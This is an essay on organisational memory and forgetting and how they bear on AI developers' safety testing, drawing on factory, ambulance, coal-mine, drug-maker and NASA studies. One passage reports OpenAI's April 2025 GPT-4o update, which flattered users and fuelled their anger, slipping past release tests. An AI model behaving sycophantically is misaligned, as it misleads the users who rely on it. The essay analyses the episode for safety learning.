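# Organisational memory and the continuity of AI safety work that depends on a few people

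## What does it mean for safety work to rest on a few people?

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do a lot of work to keep those models from causing harm. They test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, monitor its behaviour afterwards and investigate when something goes wrong. Often a handful of committed people set up this work and still keep it going. What happens to it when they leave depends partly on organisational memory, management researchers' term for information from an organisation's past that can still affect its present decisions.

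Suppose that a researcher at one of these companies designs a test of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The test has 100 questions. The researcher sets the threshold at 40, and the company may not release a model that scores higher without extra safeguards. The threshold looks low, but the researcher chose it because the automatic grader rejected many correct answers for their format in early trials, so a model that scores 40 has answered about 60 questions correctly. The researcher mentions this at a meeting but writes down only the number, and a year later takes a job elsewhere. The next model scores 45. Someone with a deadline proposes raising the threshold to 50, arguing that 40 was always overcautious. The team still has the test, the threshold and the rule, but nobody in the room knows about the grading problem that makes raising the threshold a mistake.

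### Where an organisation keeps its past

Research on organisational memory usually starts from a 1991 article by the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson, which defines it as stored information from an organisation's history that "can be brought to bear on present decisions" (quoted in Fiedler and Welpe, 2010, *How do organizations remember?*). More than 300 later articles had cited the article when Anderson and Sun (2010) examined its influence in *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*

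The second half of that definition matters as much as the first. In *Through Internet and Friends*, a study of the city administration in Malmö, Sweden, a civil servant described discovering by accident, during a search, that colleagues had investigated the same case ten years before. The old report had been in storage all along, but it could not affect a decision by people who did not know about it.

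Walsh and Ungson named six places that hold an organisation's memory, five inside the organisation and one outside. The table follows the descriptions in *A Literature Review on Organizational Memory from 1991 to 2021* (Florescu and Ispas, 2022) and adds examples from safety testing.

| Place | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | What people recall, believe and value | The researcher remembers why the threshold is 40 |
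| Culture | Shared language, symbols, stories and beliefs | Staff retell how a model once passed every test and misbehaved after release, so they distrust an easy pass |
| Transformations (routines) | Procedures, rules and systems | A program runs the test on each new model and flags any score above 40 |
| Structure | Roles | The head of testing must sign before a release |
| Ecology (the workplace) | The organisation's internal setting | Testers sit beside the people who train the models and hear early of changes |
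| External archives | Former employees, partners, consultancies, competitors | An outside testing firm keeps its results for earlier models |

When the researcher leaves, the company keeps the program, the post and the seating plan. In theory, the researcher also remains part of its memory, as an external archive. Florescu and Ispas doubt this because they think it is almost impossible to recover what a dismissed employee knew in time for a decision. They would count outside sources as memory only where the organisation can reach them, and they likewise exclude current employees who will not share what they know.

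A document explaining the threshold has no obvious row in the table. Ackerman and Halverson, in *Considering an Organization's Memory*, assume that Walsh and Ungson left out internal files and databases by oversight. Adding records fixes the list, but it would not have helped the team in the example, whose records were in order. Wedel's conceptual paper *Contextual Memory Intelligence* (2025) argues that this is normal, and that companies file the slides and documents that contain a decision but seldom the reasons for it or the alternatives they rejected. Archivists seem to agree. In its glossary, the Society of American Archivists uses "institutional memory" mainly for unrecorded recollections, especially the stories that explain why people made certain decisions.

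One weakness of stories is that they can change as people retell them. *The Relationship of Organizational Identity and Memory in Knowledge Creation* (Casey and Olson, 2003) reviews a school of sociology which holds that groups rework their past to suit present needs, often under the influence of whoever has power. Other sociologists it discusses think that ritual and commemoration keep the core of a story steady. If the first school is right, people under pressure to release a model could come to attribute a strict threshold to the nervousness of those who set it, and forget the original reasons for it.

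The six places are a useful checklist, but there is less evidence for them than the article's fame suggests. Ackerman and Halverson point out that Walsh and Ungson neither did empirical work nor cited any. Fiedler and Welpe later surveyed 122 people at multi-unit firms in German-speaking Europe. More standardised procedures were associated with better organisational memory, and the practice of writing down and storing knowledge accounted for all of that association. The survey cannot show which came first, but it gives some reason to doubt that standardised procedures preserve much unless people also record what they know.

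### Tacit knowledge and transactive memory

The reason for the threshold of 40 would have fitted in one sentence. Tacit knowledge is harder to save because its holder can use it but cannot fully put it into words. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a good example. Before a release, experienced staff spend a long time talking with the new model in what they informally call "vibe checks", and they judge partly by taste whether it behaves as it should. In April 2025 some of them felt that an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, was slightly off, but none of them explicitly flagged the fault, which was sycophancy. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. A successor could read every guideline these testers had read and still miss what they noticed.

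Transactive memory is a group's shared knowledge of who in it knows what, an idea the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues developed in the 1980s. Each member remembers some things in detail and knows roughly whom to ask about the rest. When a colleague leaves, the others lose what that person knew, and their knowledge of whom to ask is out of date. They also lose the departing colleague's knowledge of who knows what.

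A group can damage this kind of memory without losing anybody. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, recruited 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months. Some people worked with their partner and others with a stranger from another couple. Without talking, each pair studied 64 sentences on seven subjects, such as history and food, and tried to remember the underlined items between them. The experimenters told only some pairs which partner should take which subjects. Among pairs without these instructions, couples recalled an average of 31.4 items and strangers 27.6, a difference the psychologists call not particularly robust. The instructions had a larger effect. Couples who received them recalled only 23.8 items on average, while strangers recalled 30.1. The couples already had an unspoken division of labour, and the assigned one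 apparently interfered with it.

The result comes from dating couples and word lists, which are very different from a company, but it suggests one way a reorganisation could do harm. After two safety teams swap duties, each might assume for some months that the other is keeping track of the biology test.

Ackerman and Halverson saw how much ordinary work depends on directories of this sort. Over 18 months, they studied a telephone helpline for personnel questions at a Silicon Valley company. At the start of one call about a missing eye-care benefit, an agent they call Joan used three software systems, the telephone system and a piece of scrap paper, mostly to move information from one to the next. Her skill lay largely in knowing which source to use, and a replacement with the same equipment would still have had to learn this.

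### The tasks that have to continue

A safety function is a task that somebody must keep doing for the sake of safety, whoever that somebody is. An AI developer has at least five:

- testing models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release
- deciding whether to release a model, restrict it or hold it back
- monitoring how released models behave
- investigating incidents and correcting what allowed them
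- keeping up the safety framework, which is the developer's published set of rules for testing its models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous

OpenAI went through most of these in little more than a week during the GPT-4o episode. The formal tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although researchers elsewhere in the company were already working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers were uneasy, but managers gave more weight to the good results. The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, monitoring had made the problem clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. On May 2 the company published its account of what had gone wrong and promised to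 treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. That promise changed the review process rather than the framework itself, but it is the same sort of upkeep.

### Knowledge, authority and will

When a safety researcher leaves, an organisation may lose knowledge, authority or will. Authority here means the power to stop a release, or at least to make those who decide wait. Will means the readiness to press a concern when everyone else would like to move on. An organisation can lose any one of these and keep the others, and the remedies differ. Better notes, for example, won't give a successor the authority to delay a release.

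An organisation can fill a post and still lose what the previous holder knew. *Staff motivation and schools' capacities to sustain an intervention to prevent bullying* (2025) followed English secondary schools that had trained staff in a new approach to conflict between pupils. Interviewees knew what had happened to 32 of the 40 people with in-depth training, and 11 of those 32 had left during the trial. Several of their replacements had received no handover on what the programme was for. Similarly, a new head of testing could have full power to block a model and fully intend to use it, but not know that a score of 45 is alarming.

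*Cocooning Nurse Autonomy in Türkiye* describes the reverse case, in which people have knowledge but lack authority. In the hospitals it covers, nurses tended to carry the memory of specialised units more than doctors did. One manager recalled that after a plane crash, staff turned a disused clinic into an emergency ward within an hour, which the manager credited to institutional experience. Yet nurses usually needed the support of a sympathetic senior doctor to make changes across the hospital, even to nursing procedures. These nurses had never held the authority, so they did not strictly lose it. An AI developer might lose it when the founder of its testing team leaves. If the chief executive used to delay a launch whenever the founder asked, out of personal trust, the successor would inherit the title and the files but not the trust. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position in April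 2025, when they sensed a problem but their doubts were not enough to hold back the update.

A loss of will is the hardest to observe, because a project that nobody pushes tends to fade without anyone deciding to end it. A clinical lead quoted in *Implementation of large, multi-site hospital interventions* remembered real enthusiasm for a new model of care, but then new staff and other projects arrived and the change "wasn't pushed". The lead could still describe the project well, so some knowledge had outlasted the drive, though the study treats the loss of knowledge and of momentum together. People can also lose the will to do the work because they suffered for doing it. In *The invisible frontline* (2025), on public health workers in Colombia during the COVID-19 pandemic, a local decision-maker said the job had brought only problems, listed three state bodies with powers of audit or prosecution,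 and vowed never to hold such a post again. The emergency had left better infrastructure, but many of the experienced people had moved on or had not had their contracts renewed.

### Key people and standing institutions

A function has key-person dependence if it would stop or fail if one or a few particular people left. Software researchers measure this with the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose loss would stall a project. In a standing institution, by contrast, duties, budget and authority belong to posts rather than to the people who fill them. If the head of testing resigns, the company has to appoint a successor, who from the first day has the authority to stop a release.

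Most real arrangements fall between depending entirely on particular people and not depending on them at all. *Organizational Forgetting in Higher Education* (Sune and Fernandez, 2009) describes an example in a Spanish university department, based on 52 interviews about 33 changes of staff in 25 courses. A new lecturer needed about four times the normal preparation in the first semester and at least three semesters to become expert. Courses with standardised materials and procedures suffered less from a change of lecturer. But each of those courses still depended on a coordinator, who had usually set the standards, and when the coordinator changed, the course took much longer to settle. This was a pilot study in one department, and it relied on what colleagues remembered.

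Sune and Fernandez also review two studies that point to a downside of structure. In an experiment that Rao and Argote published in 2006, groups with set roles and routines coped better with changes in membership than groups without them, but did no better when membership was stable. In Kathleen Carley's computer simulations, hierarchies lost less than teams when people left, but teams often learned faster. Slow learning is a serious drawback in work on AI models, because the models being tested change every few months.

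A practice can therefore last without being good. In April 2025, OpenAI had an established release process with several kinds of test and expert review, but it let a sycophantic update through because the tests measured the wrong things. Even if every member of staff had stayed for ten years, the gap would have remained until somebody noticed it. *Level and contributing factors of health data quality and information use*, a study of health records in Ethiopia, argues that a practice keeps its momentum through staff changes once it has become part of the culture, which would presumably also be true of a bad practice.

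Safety work that depends on a few people can still be good while they are there. An expert may catch what a fixed procedure misses. But the expert may also be wrong, and colleagues who have always deferred to them will find it hard to tell. Departures can even help. In the English schools, two members of staff thought that the programme would advance faster if the colleagues who resisted it left.

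## How quickly do organisations forget, and how much of it is due to people leaving?

Organisational forgetting is the unintended loss of knowledge that an organisation once had. Economists and management researchers have measured it mostly in factories and shops, where they can count what workers produce, time how long it takes, and check whether the work slows down again after a quiet spell or a change of staff. Their estimates of how much experience survives a year range from almost none to perhaps all of it. There is less evidence on how much of the loss is due to people leaving. Only one study follows individual workers closely enough to separate departures from fading skill, and it attributes the larger share of the loss to departures.

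### The standard model

In 1936 T. P. Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. This learning curve gives all experience the same weight, however old it is, so an aircraft from twenty years ago counts as much as one from last month. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple published a study of wartime shipyards in which old experience could lose its value. Their model, which most later researchers have adopted, is

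K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here K(t) is the stock of knowledge at the start of a period, q(t−1) is the experience gained during the previous period, and λ is the retention rate, the share of the old stock left after one period. If λ is 1, no knowledge is lost and the model becomes the ordinary learning curve.

Suppose a new team runs 100 safety tests a year and λ is 0.61 a year, the figure that *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) gives for aircraft production. After one year the team has 100 tests' worth of experience. After two it has 161, made up of 61 remaining from the first year and 100 from the second. After three it has 198. The gains shrink because a larger stock of experience loses more each year. The stock levels off when the yearly loss equals the yearly gain, at q/(1−λ), or 100/0.39, which is about 256 tests or 2.6 years' worth of work. If the team stopped testing, 61% of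 the stock would be left after one year and 37% after two.

The exact ceiling depends on the length of the model's time step. Benkard's own model uses monthly steps and a monthly retention rate of 0.96, so experience begins to fade within the year in which the firm gains it, and the stock levels off at 25 months' worth.

Nobody can observe K directly, so researchers infer it from performance. The usual equation is L = AK^θ, where L is the labour needed for one unit of output, A is a constant and θ is a negative number that describes how strongly experience reduces labour. They then find the values of λ and θ that best fit the firm's records. This works only if production has been uneven. As Benkard points out, the records of a smoothly running programme might fit a learning rate of 20% with no forgetting about as well as a learning rate of 25% with 5% forgetting. A slump helps distinguish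 the two, because labour per unit should rise afterwards only if the firm has forgotten something.

### Shipyards, pizza shops and aircraft

Argote, Beckman and Epple applied the model to American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. They concluded that the yards quickly lost what they had learned in production. According to Benkard, only 5 to 15% of experience lasted from one year to the next.

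Pizza shops appeared to forget even faster. For *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) collected weekly data for a year and a half from 36 shops in southwestern Pennsylvania owned by ten franchisees. The cost of making a pizza fell significantly as the shops gained experience, but Sune and Fernandez report that only 47.4% of the shops' knowledge at the start of a month remained at the end. At that rate, almost none would remain after a year. Benkard also applies the range of 5 to 15% to the pizza shops, but seems to have read a weekly rate as a monthly one, since retaining 47.4% a month corresponds to retaining about 83% a week.

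Benkard had unusually detailed data from Lockheed, which supplied the direct labour hours for 238 of its 250 L-1011 TriStars. Lockheed built these wide-body airliners between 1970 and 1984, at rates that varied from 4 to 42 a year. At first the hours per aircraft fell, as the learning curve predicts. The 112th aircraft, built in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had taken. Then demand for airliners slumped and the hours per aircraft began to rise. They reached a new peak with the 181st aircraft, in March 1980, when production had already picked up again.

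The ordinary learning curve cannot produce such a rise. Letting experience fade over time cut the model's squared error by more than three-quarters. Benkard's preferred estimate was that Lockheed kept 96% of its experience from month to month, or 61% over a year. Benkard also considered two other explanations. There was a strike in late 1977, but Lockheed was building very few aircraft at the time, and adding the strike to the equations explained nothing. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll, the hours per aircraft should have peaked during the slump rather than the recovery.

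That estimate also accounts for a new version of the aircraft, with a shorter fuselage, which Lockheed began building in 1978. Only about 70% of the experience from one version carried over to the other. When Benkard treated the two versions as the same product, estimated retention fell from 61% a year to 55% (0.952 a month), because some of the difficulty of building an unfamiliar version was counted as forgetting.

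The same kind of error may have been much larger in the shipyard study. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives to re-estimate how quickly the yards forgot. The new rates were far lower than the published ones, and may well be zero. The records were detailed enough for Thompson to control for changes in the mix of products, try other forms of the learning curve and examine labour turnover. Product mix could matter because a yard that switches to an unfamiliar type of ship needs more hours, and these extra hours will look like forgetting in a model that treats all ships alike.

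How much the yards had learned in the first place was also in doubt. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) used previously unavailable records to show that rising output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, was strongly associated with investment in plant and equipment. Thompson's later review of the field, *Learning by Doing* (2010), concluded that prolonged productivity growth generally has some cause besides the passive accumulation of experience. If researchers credit experience with gains that came from new equipment, they will probably also misjudge how fast experience fades.

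I would therefore be wrong to rest much on the shipyard figure.

Two of the same researchers produced the pizza estimate using a similar method, so it deserves some caution too. Benkard's estimate is harder to dismiss, because Lockheed kept its production process almost unchanged while the labour hours per aircraft rose.

Two further studies fall between these extremes. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) measured how long ambulance firms in Mississippi took to get injured patients to hospital after an alert. The firms kept about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* covers 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer and 2,732 of their quality initiatives. Each year the suppliers lost more than 16% of the quality gains that came from everyday practice and 13% of those from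 deliberate initiatives.

| Setting | What the researchers measured | Estimated retention | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza shops | Cost per unit | 47% a month | Almost nothing |
| Shipyards, 1990 estimate | Productivity | Reported by year | 5–15% |
| Shipyards, 2007 estimate | Productivity | Much higher than in 1990 | Perhaps everything |
| Ambulance firms | Time to hospital | 70% a quarter | 24% |
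| Aircraft | Labour hours per aircraft | 96% a month | 61% |
| Car-parts suppliers | Gains in quality | Reported by year | About 84–87% |

Forgetting reduces performance more when experience helped more to begin with, so a low retention rate does not always mean a large loss. With Benkard's estimate of −0.63 for θ, a year without production would raise the labour needed for the next TriStar by about 37%. Ambulance firms forget faster but lose less performance as a result. David and Brachet found that a paramedic with 50% more experience delivered patients only about 40 seconds sooner, on journeys that averaged 36 minutes.

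### What departures contribute

The early studies found little sign that departures mattered. Argote, Beckman and Epple included hiring and firing in their shipyard model, and neither made a significant difference to productivity. Darr and colleagues suspected that high turnover caused some of the forgetting in pizza shops, but their data did not confirm it.

David and Brachet offer a good reason why such tests might miss the effect. A turnover rate measures how many people leave, so a firm has the same rate whether it loses its most experienced paramedic or a beginner. In their data, high rates of hiring and separation at first seemed to be associated with slower ambulances, but the association largely disappeared once they compared each area only with itself over time. They suggest it arose because small rural firms have both higher turnover rates and longer distances to drive.

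David and Brachet solved this by following individual paramedics, whom Mississippi's records identify on each run. They used about 613,000 trauma runs between 1991 and 2005 to reconstruct how much experience each paramedic had at any time, then analysed about 140,000 runs from 2001 onwards. Ambulances suit this kind of study because dispatchers send the nearest available crew. If they sent the best crews to the worst accidents, experienced paramedics could look slow because their cases were harder.

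David and Brachet used these records to estimate that the firm retained 77% of a paramedic's experience each quarter if the paramedic stayed and 37% if the paramedic left. So when a paramedic with 100 runs' worth of experience leaves, the firm loses 63 runs' worth within three months. Of that loss, 23 runs' worth is fading skill, which would have happened anyway, and the other 40 is due to the departure. The firm presumably keeps some of the experience because colleagues have learned from the person who left.

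After a further adjustment for what newcomers contribute, David and Brachet attribute about 62% of organisational forgetting to turnover. That figure assumes that a complete novice replaces an average paramedic. The share would be lower in a firm where most people stay, and in a year without departures all the forgetting would come from fading skill. The rate for leavers is rather imprecise, with a standard error of 0.07, but even a value well above 0.37 would leave a substantial gap between the experience of those who stay and those who go.

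Losing people and losing skills through lack of practice call for different remedies, which can conflict. Better pay or safer conditions may persuade people to stay, while refresher training and regular practice keep their skills fresh. David and Brachet note that flexible schedules might make paramedics less likely to leave but also allow longer gaps between runs. In their data, each extra day since a paramedic's last trauma run added about one second to the next run, so the gaps would have to be long to matter much.

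Hiring can also lower an organisation's average experience, even if nobody leaves. In *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, López and Suñé followed a line of workers who cut salted codfish with mechanical saws, over 225 shifts in 2005 and 2006. The company could not stock the fish for more than two months, so it hired temporary workers when demand peaked. Before they arrived, the permanent staff worked more than 20% faster than the company's standard. The newcomers were cautious around the blades, and the line fell to about 20% below the standard. Efficiency recovered once the line again consisted almost entirely of experienced workers.

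López and Suñé call this "forgetting" because the average experience on the line fell. "Dilution" might be a better word, since the veterans still knew how to cut fish. The study covers only 12 workers, but it found that efficiency dropped each time a new temporary worker joined, whereas a constant retention rate would imply a small decline every week. An AI developer that doubles its testing team in a few months might see a similar drop, even if all of its original testers stay.

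Moving people around inside a company can have much the same effect as losing them. At Lockheed, a union agreement gave senior workers the right to move into better jobs when these became free, and to displace junior colleagues during layoffs. According to Benkard, one vacancy could set off as many as ten moves, and each worker who moved might need retraining. Managers provoked the 1977 strike to try to end the arrangement, but they gave in. Benkard thinks this reshuffling helps explain why Lockheed's experience faded so quickly. The aircraft data cannot show how much of the loss came from reshuffling, from departures or from workers forgetting what they had learned.

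### Structure as a buffer

If organisations forget because people leave, how much they forget should depend on how they divide their work. Argote, Beckman and Epple presumed that something in the shipyards' structure had protected them from turnover. Carley's 1992 simulations suggest how it could have done so. Turnover harmed hierarchies less than it harmed teams because, as Sune and Fernandez explain, managers limited the damage that any one analyst could do. A novice's bad judgement had to pass through someone more experienced before it could affect the final decision. This protection presumably weakens when a manager leaves.

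Rao and Argote's experiment also found that losing members did less harm to groups with set roles and routines. Even among these groups, though, those with stable membership improved more than those that lost members. A safety team with good procedures should therefore expect departures to slow it down, but by less than they would slow a team that improvises.

Specialisation, by contrast, makes departures more damaging. In the university department that Sune and Fernandez studied, losing a lecturer did more harm to courses where each lecturer covered separate material than to courses where any lecturer could teach any of the material. Standardised materials reduced the difference. Safety teams often need specialists to do difficult work, so a developer cannot simply avoid specialisation, but it can expect a greater loss when a specialist leaves.

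Moderate turnover may do no harm. Sune and Fernandez cite a 2004 study by Glebbeek and Bax of a temporary employment agency, in which high turnover reduced the performance of its offices because departing staff took their knowledge of clients' preferences with them. Low turnover had a neutral or even positive effect, although the support for this pattern was limited.

### How far production data apply to safety work

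Benkard doubts that forgetting is important in every industry. The aircraft, ship and franchise studies all concerned labour-intensive work with relatively high turnover, in which individual workers did much of the learning. Expert testing and incident investigation at an AI developer are probably also labour-intensive and dependent on what individuals learn. But the output measures in these studies are a poor guide to whether work is safe.

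The Liberty ships are the clearest example. Thompson's 1997 paper measured the quality of Calship's vessels by the probability that they would develop serious fractures, which threatened the lives of their crews, and found that quality fell as output per worker rose. Anyone who judged the yard by its productivity would have thought it was improving, even as its ships became more dangerous. After its founders left, a testing team could similarly evaluate more models each month just because the new staff investigated fewer odd results.

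The ambulance study has a milder version of this problem. David and Brachet measured speed because Mississippi did not systematically collect the patient data needed to study survival. Speed is a reasonable measure for trauma care, but earlier research that they review found that people lose speed sooner than accuracy, and that skills fade most in tasks with fixed steps. An expert judging whether a model's behaviour is suspicious relies less on speed and fixed steps, so their skill may fade more slowly than a paramedic's. Departures would then account for more of whatever the organisation loses. If people who stayed kept 95% of their experience each quarter instead of 77%, and the figure for leavers remained 37%, the departure would account for about 92% of the loss when someone left.

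David and Brachet note, however, that a firm loses less when staff leave if changing technology has made some of their experience obsolete. AI models change every few months, so some of what a departing tester knows about the current model would soon have been useless anyway. A trick for exposing a fault in one model may not work on the next, though a sense of how test results can mislead should stay useful for much longer.

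The standard model also treats every unit of experience as equal. That is reasonable for making aircraft or pizzas, but one serious incident may teach a safety team more than a hundred routine tests. If incidents are rare, the team has few chances to replace what it loses, which is one reason to look separately at how long the lessons of accidents last. A small team also loses knowledge unevenly. A team of four might lose hardly any for two years, then lose a large part of it when one person resigns. An annual rate of 61% could therefore be a fair average across many such teams without being a good estimate for any of them.

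The study of car-parts suppliers comes closest to safety work because it measures quality. Knowledge built into the suppliers' technology faded less than knowledge held in routines or by people, and the gains from quality assurance did not fade, unlike those from process improvements. This is some reason to automate tests where possible. But Easterby-Smith and Lyles, who study organisational learning, point out that organisations may also forget why they established particular systems and routines. The biology test with its threshold of 40 would run just as fast after the researcher who designed it had left, so the company could not tell from measures of output that it had forgotten why the threshold was so low.

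## How long do the lessons of an accident last?

A safety team may go years without a serious incident, so what its members learn from one has to last a long time. The best-known measurement comes from American coal mines, where a fatal accident made another much less likely for about two years, but the risk returned to its earlier level after about five. Later evidence makes those figures less certain. It is also unclear how much of the renewed risk comes from forgetting, since people can remember an accident well and still stop acting on its lessons. The record of NASA, which lost two space shuttles 17 years apart, helps to distinguish forgetting a lesson from no longer acting on it.

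### Deaths in coal mines

Before Madsen's *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009), researchers had mostly examined disasters one at a time, and they disagreed about whether organisations learn from them. Some thought that managers dismiss a disaster as a fluke, or that investigators look for somebody to blame and miss the causes. Madsen used federal records of 20,864 US coal mines and 938 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2006 to estimate how a mine's past accidents affected its chance of having another.

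According to BYU, Madsen's university, a fatal accident reduced the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years. The effect then began to fade and was gone after about five years. A minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by only 7%, and only for a year. Madsen had expected disasters to make mines safer, but had not expected the effect to fade so soon.

The 85% estimate is probably based on a small number of second accidents. Madsen estimates that a given mine has a fatal accident once every 250 years. At that rate, 938 mines chosen at random would have seven or eight fatal accidents in two years, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. Mines that have already had a fatal accident are presumably larger or more dangerous than average, so the real numbers would be higher. Even so, a few more or fewer deaths could change the estimate considerably.

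A later study, *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015), found a much weaker effect. It followed underground mines quarter by quarter from 2000 to 2014. After a death at a mine, the rate of less severe accidents there fell by 14%, but the rate of severe ones did not change significantly. The two studies cover different periods, and severe accidents are so rare that the later study could have missed a real fall. Still, if deaths reliably made mines 85% safer, the later data would probably show some sign of it. The later study looks back only two years from each quarter, so it cannot show whether any effect lasts for five years.

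Inspectors paid more attention to a mine after a death there. In the second year they carried out 23% more inspections than average, yet severe accidents did not fall significantly. Mines reacted much more strongly when a disaster killed five or more people at another mine in the same state. In the second year after such a disaster, the fatality rate at the other mines fell by 83%, although inspectors did not visit them more often. Their productivity fell by 11%, and the number of managers in the state's coal industry rose by 41%.

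Gowrisankaran and colleagues interpret this as a change in incentives. After a disaster, mine owners expect the next accident to bring larger penalties and more public anger, so they give up some output for safety. If that is right, the disaster increased owners' motivation to prevent accidents more than their knowledge of how to do it. Madsen similarly thinks a death reminds miners that the job is dangerous and that they should follow the safety procedures they already have. This kind of caution could wear off even if every miner stayed.

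### Did the miners who remembered leave?

Madsen could not tell from the data why the effect faded, but conjectured that workers who leave their jobs take their memory of the accident with them. About 37% of the industry's workers leave each year.

If every worker were equally likely to leave, 63% of those at the mine during the accident would remain after one year, 40% after two and 10% after five. The five-year figure fits the conjecture well, because the protection had also gone by then. The two-year figure fits less well, because most of the witnesses would have left while the protection was only beginning to fade.

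Turnover is also rarely so even. New recruits often leave quickly while experienced workers stay. When that happens, far more than 10% of the witnesses might still be at the mine after five years, even though it had become as dangerous as before. Departures may well explain part of the fading, but probably not all of it. A better test would compare mines with high and low turnover, or follow individual miners as David and Brachet followed paramedics.

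### Failed rockets and imaginary data

The coal figures suggest that people remember a disaster for longer than a minor accident. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) found that organisations launching rockets learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that the lessons from failures faded more slowly. This would be good news for safety teams, whose most valuable lessons tend to come from things going wrong.

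The method behind the finding may be faulty. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* names this study among several that predict the result of each attempt from running totals of earlier successes and failures. The paper tests this approach on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of what had happened before. The standard analysis found that past failures significantly reduced the chance of another, even though the data contained no learning. In 1,000 repetitions with new random data, the analysis correctly found no effect in fewer than 1% of cases.

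The main reason is that, between one failure and the next, the total of past failures stays the same while the total of successes climbs. For any given number of past failures, the next failure therefore comes when the count of successes is at its highest, so successes appear to make failure more likely. Because the overall failure rate is flat, past failures must then appear to make failure less likely, as if the organisation had learned from them. Running totals also drift over time, which makes this false result look more certain than it is.

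The same researchers then examined liver transplants, using a method that estimates how one operation's outcome affects the next few instead of relying on running totals. They found little evidence that surgical teams learned from failure. In some versions of the analysis, a failure was associated with a higher chance of another. Madsen and Desai could still be right about rockets, but their study is weak evidence that they are. The coal-mine study is not on the list of affected studies, and its main results concern the time since an accident, so the criticism may not apply to it.

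Fieldwork also suggests that learning from failure is uncommon. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of failures in their organisations really deserved blame. They usually said 2 to 5%, but said that 70 to 90% were treated as deserving it. Staff who expect blame have good reason to keep quiet about small failures, which may partly explain why mines learn so little from minor accidents. Madsen recommends that investigators put less effort into punishment and more into finding out exactly what happened.

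### Swings in attention

People can also stop acting on a lesson because something else has become more urgent. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) looked for this among drug makers. UT Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of 146 companies had at least one serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. An error could be a withdrawal from the market on safety grounds, a new boxed warning on a label or a refusal by the US regulator to approve a new drug.

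After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, which the researchers took as a sign of less attention to innovation. The companies also tested drugs more and published more articles connected with new clinical trials. Over time they became less cautious and returned to other goals, which led to further errors. Polidoro reports that no company in the sample managed to focus equally on safety and innovation at the same time.

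These measures show where companies put their effort, so they do not establish that drugs became safer and then more dangerous. Some of the extra testing may also have been required, since a company whose drug the regulator has refused may need more trials to get it approved. But the study does show how a company can "forget" without losing information. A company that goes back to chasing patents still knows that it had to withdraw a drug, but it no longer gives that fact much weight.

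UT Austin lists several reasons this happens: staff turnover, new executives, reorganisation, tension with investors, and complacency after a long period without serious errors. Only the first two involve people leaving. An AI developer could keep its entire safety team and still go through the same cycle if it got a new chief executive or its investors became impatient.

The cycle can also be longer than the few years these studies cover. Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who advised the British company ICI on safety, collected cases in which a chemical company had the same kind of accident again ten or more years later. Kletz's *Lessons from Disaster* (1993) argues that organisations have no memory, because only people have memories and people move on, and it proposes ways to pass the lessons on to their successors. Kletz looked for accidents that had recurred, so the cases cannot show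 how often companies forget, but they show that a company can go a decade without repeating an accident and still not have solved the problem. By then, few of the people who dealt with the first accident are likely to be in the same jobs.

### NASA from Apollo to Challenger

NASA's history shows such a cycle in much more detail, but it is not independent evidence for the theory about drug makers. Haunschild and colleagues developed that theory from NASA's two shuttle accidents before testing it on other data.

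In January 1967, a fire in a test capsule killed three astronauts who were preparing for the first crewed Apollo flight. Congress responded by creating an outside body, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, and by requiring NASA to set up separate safety offices. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, later described the safety programme of the Moon landings as extensive, with several functions that could catch one another's mistakes. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the safety offices depended from the start on money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee.

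By 1986 the safety programme had become ineffective. NASA's Chief Engineer was responsible for safety, reliability and quality throughout the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%.

The agency had also made it harder for senior managers to hear about problems. Until 1983, each project office had to report flight safety problems and trends to the Shuttle programme's managers. The director of safety at the Johnson Space Center then submitted a change that removed most of this requirement. The director later explained that the old rules were not productive now that the Shuttle was "operational", meaning in regular service rather than under test.

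The missing reports would have been useful. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the Shuttle's two booster rockets. In the first nine flights, engineers found only one case of damage or leakage at the type of joint that later failed. More than half of the next sixteen flights had such a problem. Nobody plotted the trend. The quality director at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, told the Rogers Commission that NASA had the data and that it "just jumps off the page" once assembled.

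On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching Challenger the next day because they feared the cold would stiffen the seals. None of the 34 people on the conference call were from the safety staff, because no one had thought to invite them. Thiokol's managers eventually overruled their engineers. The next morning Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

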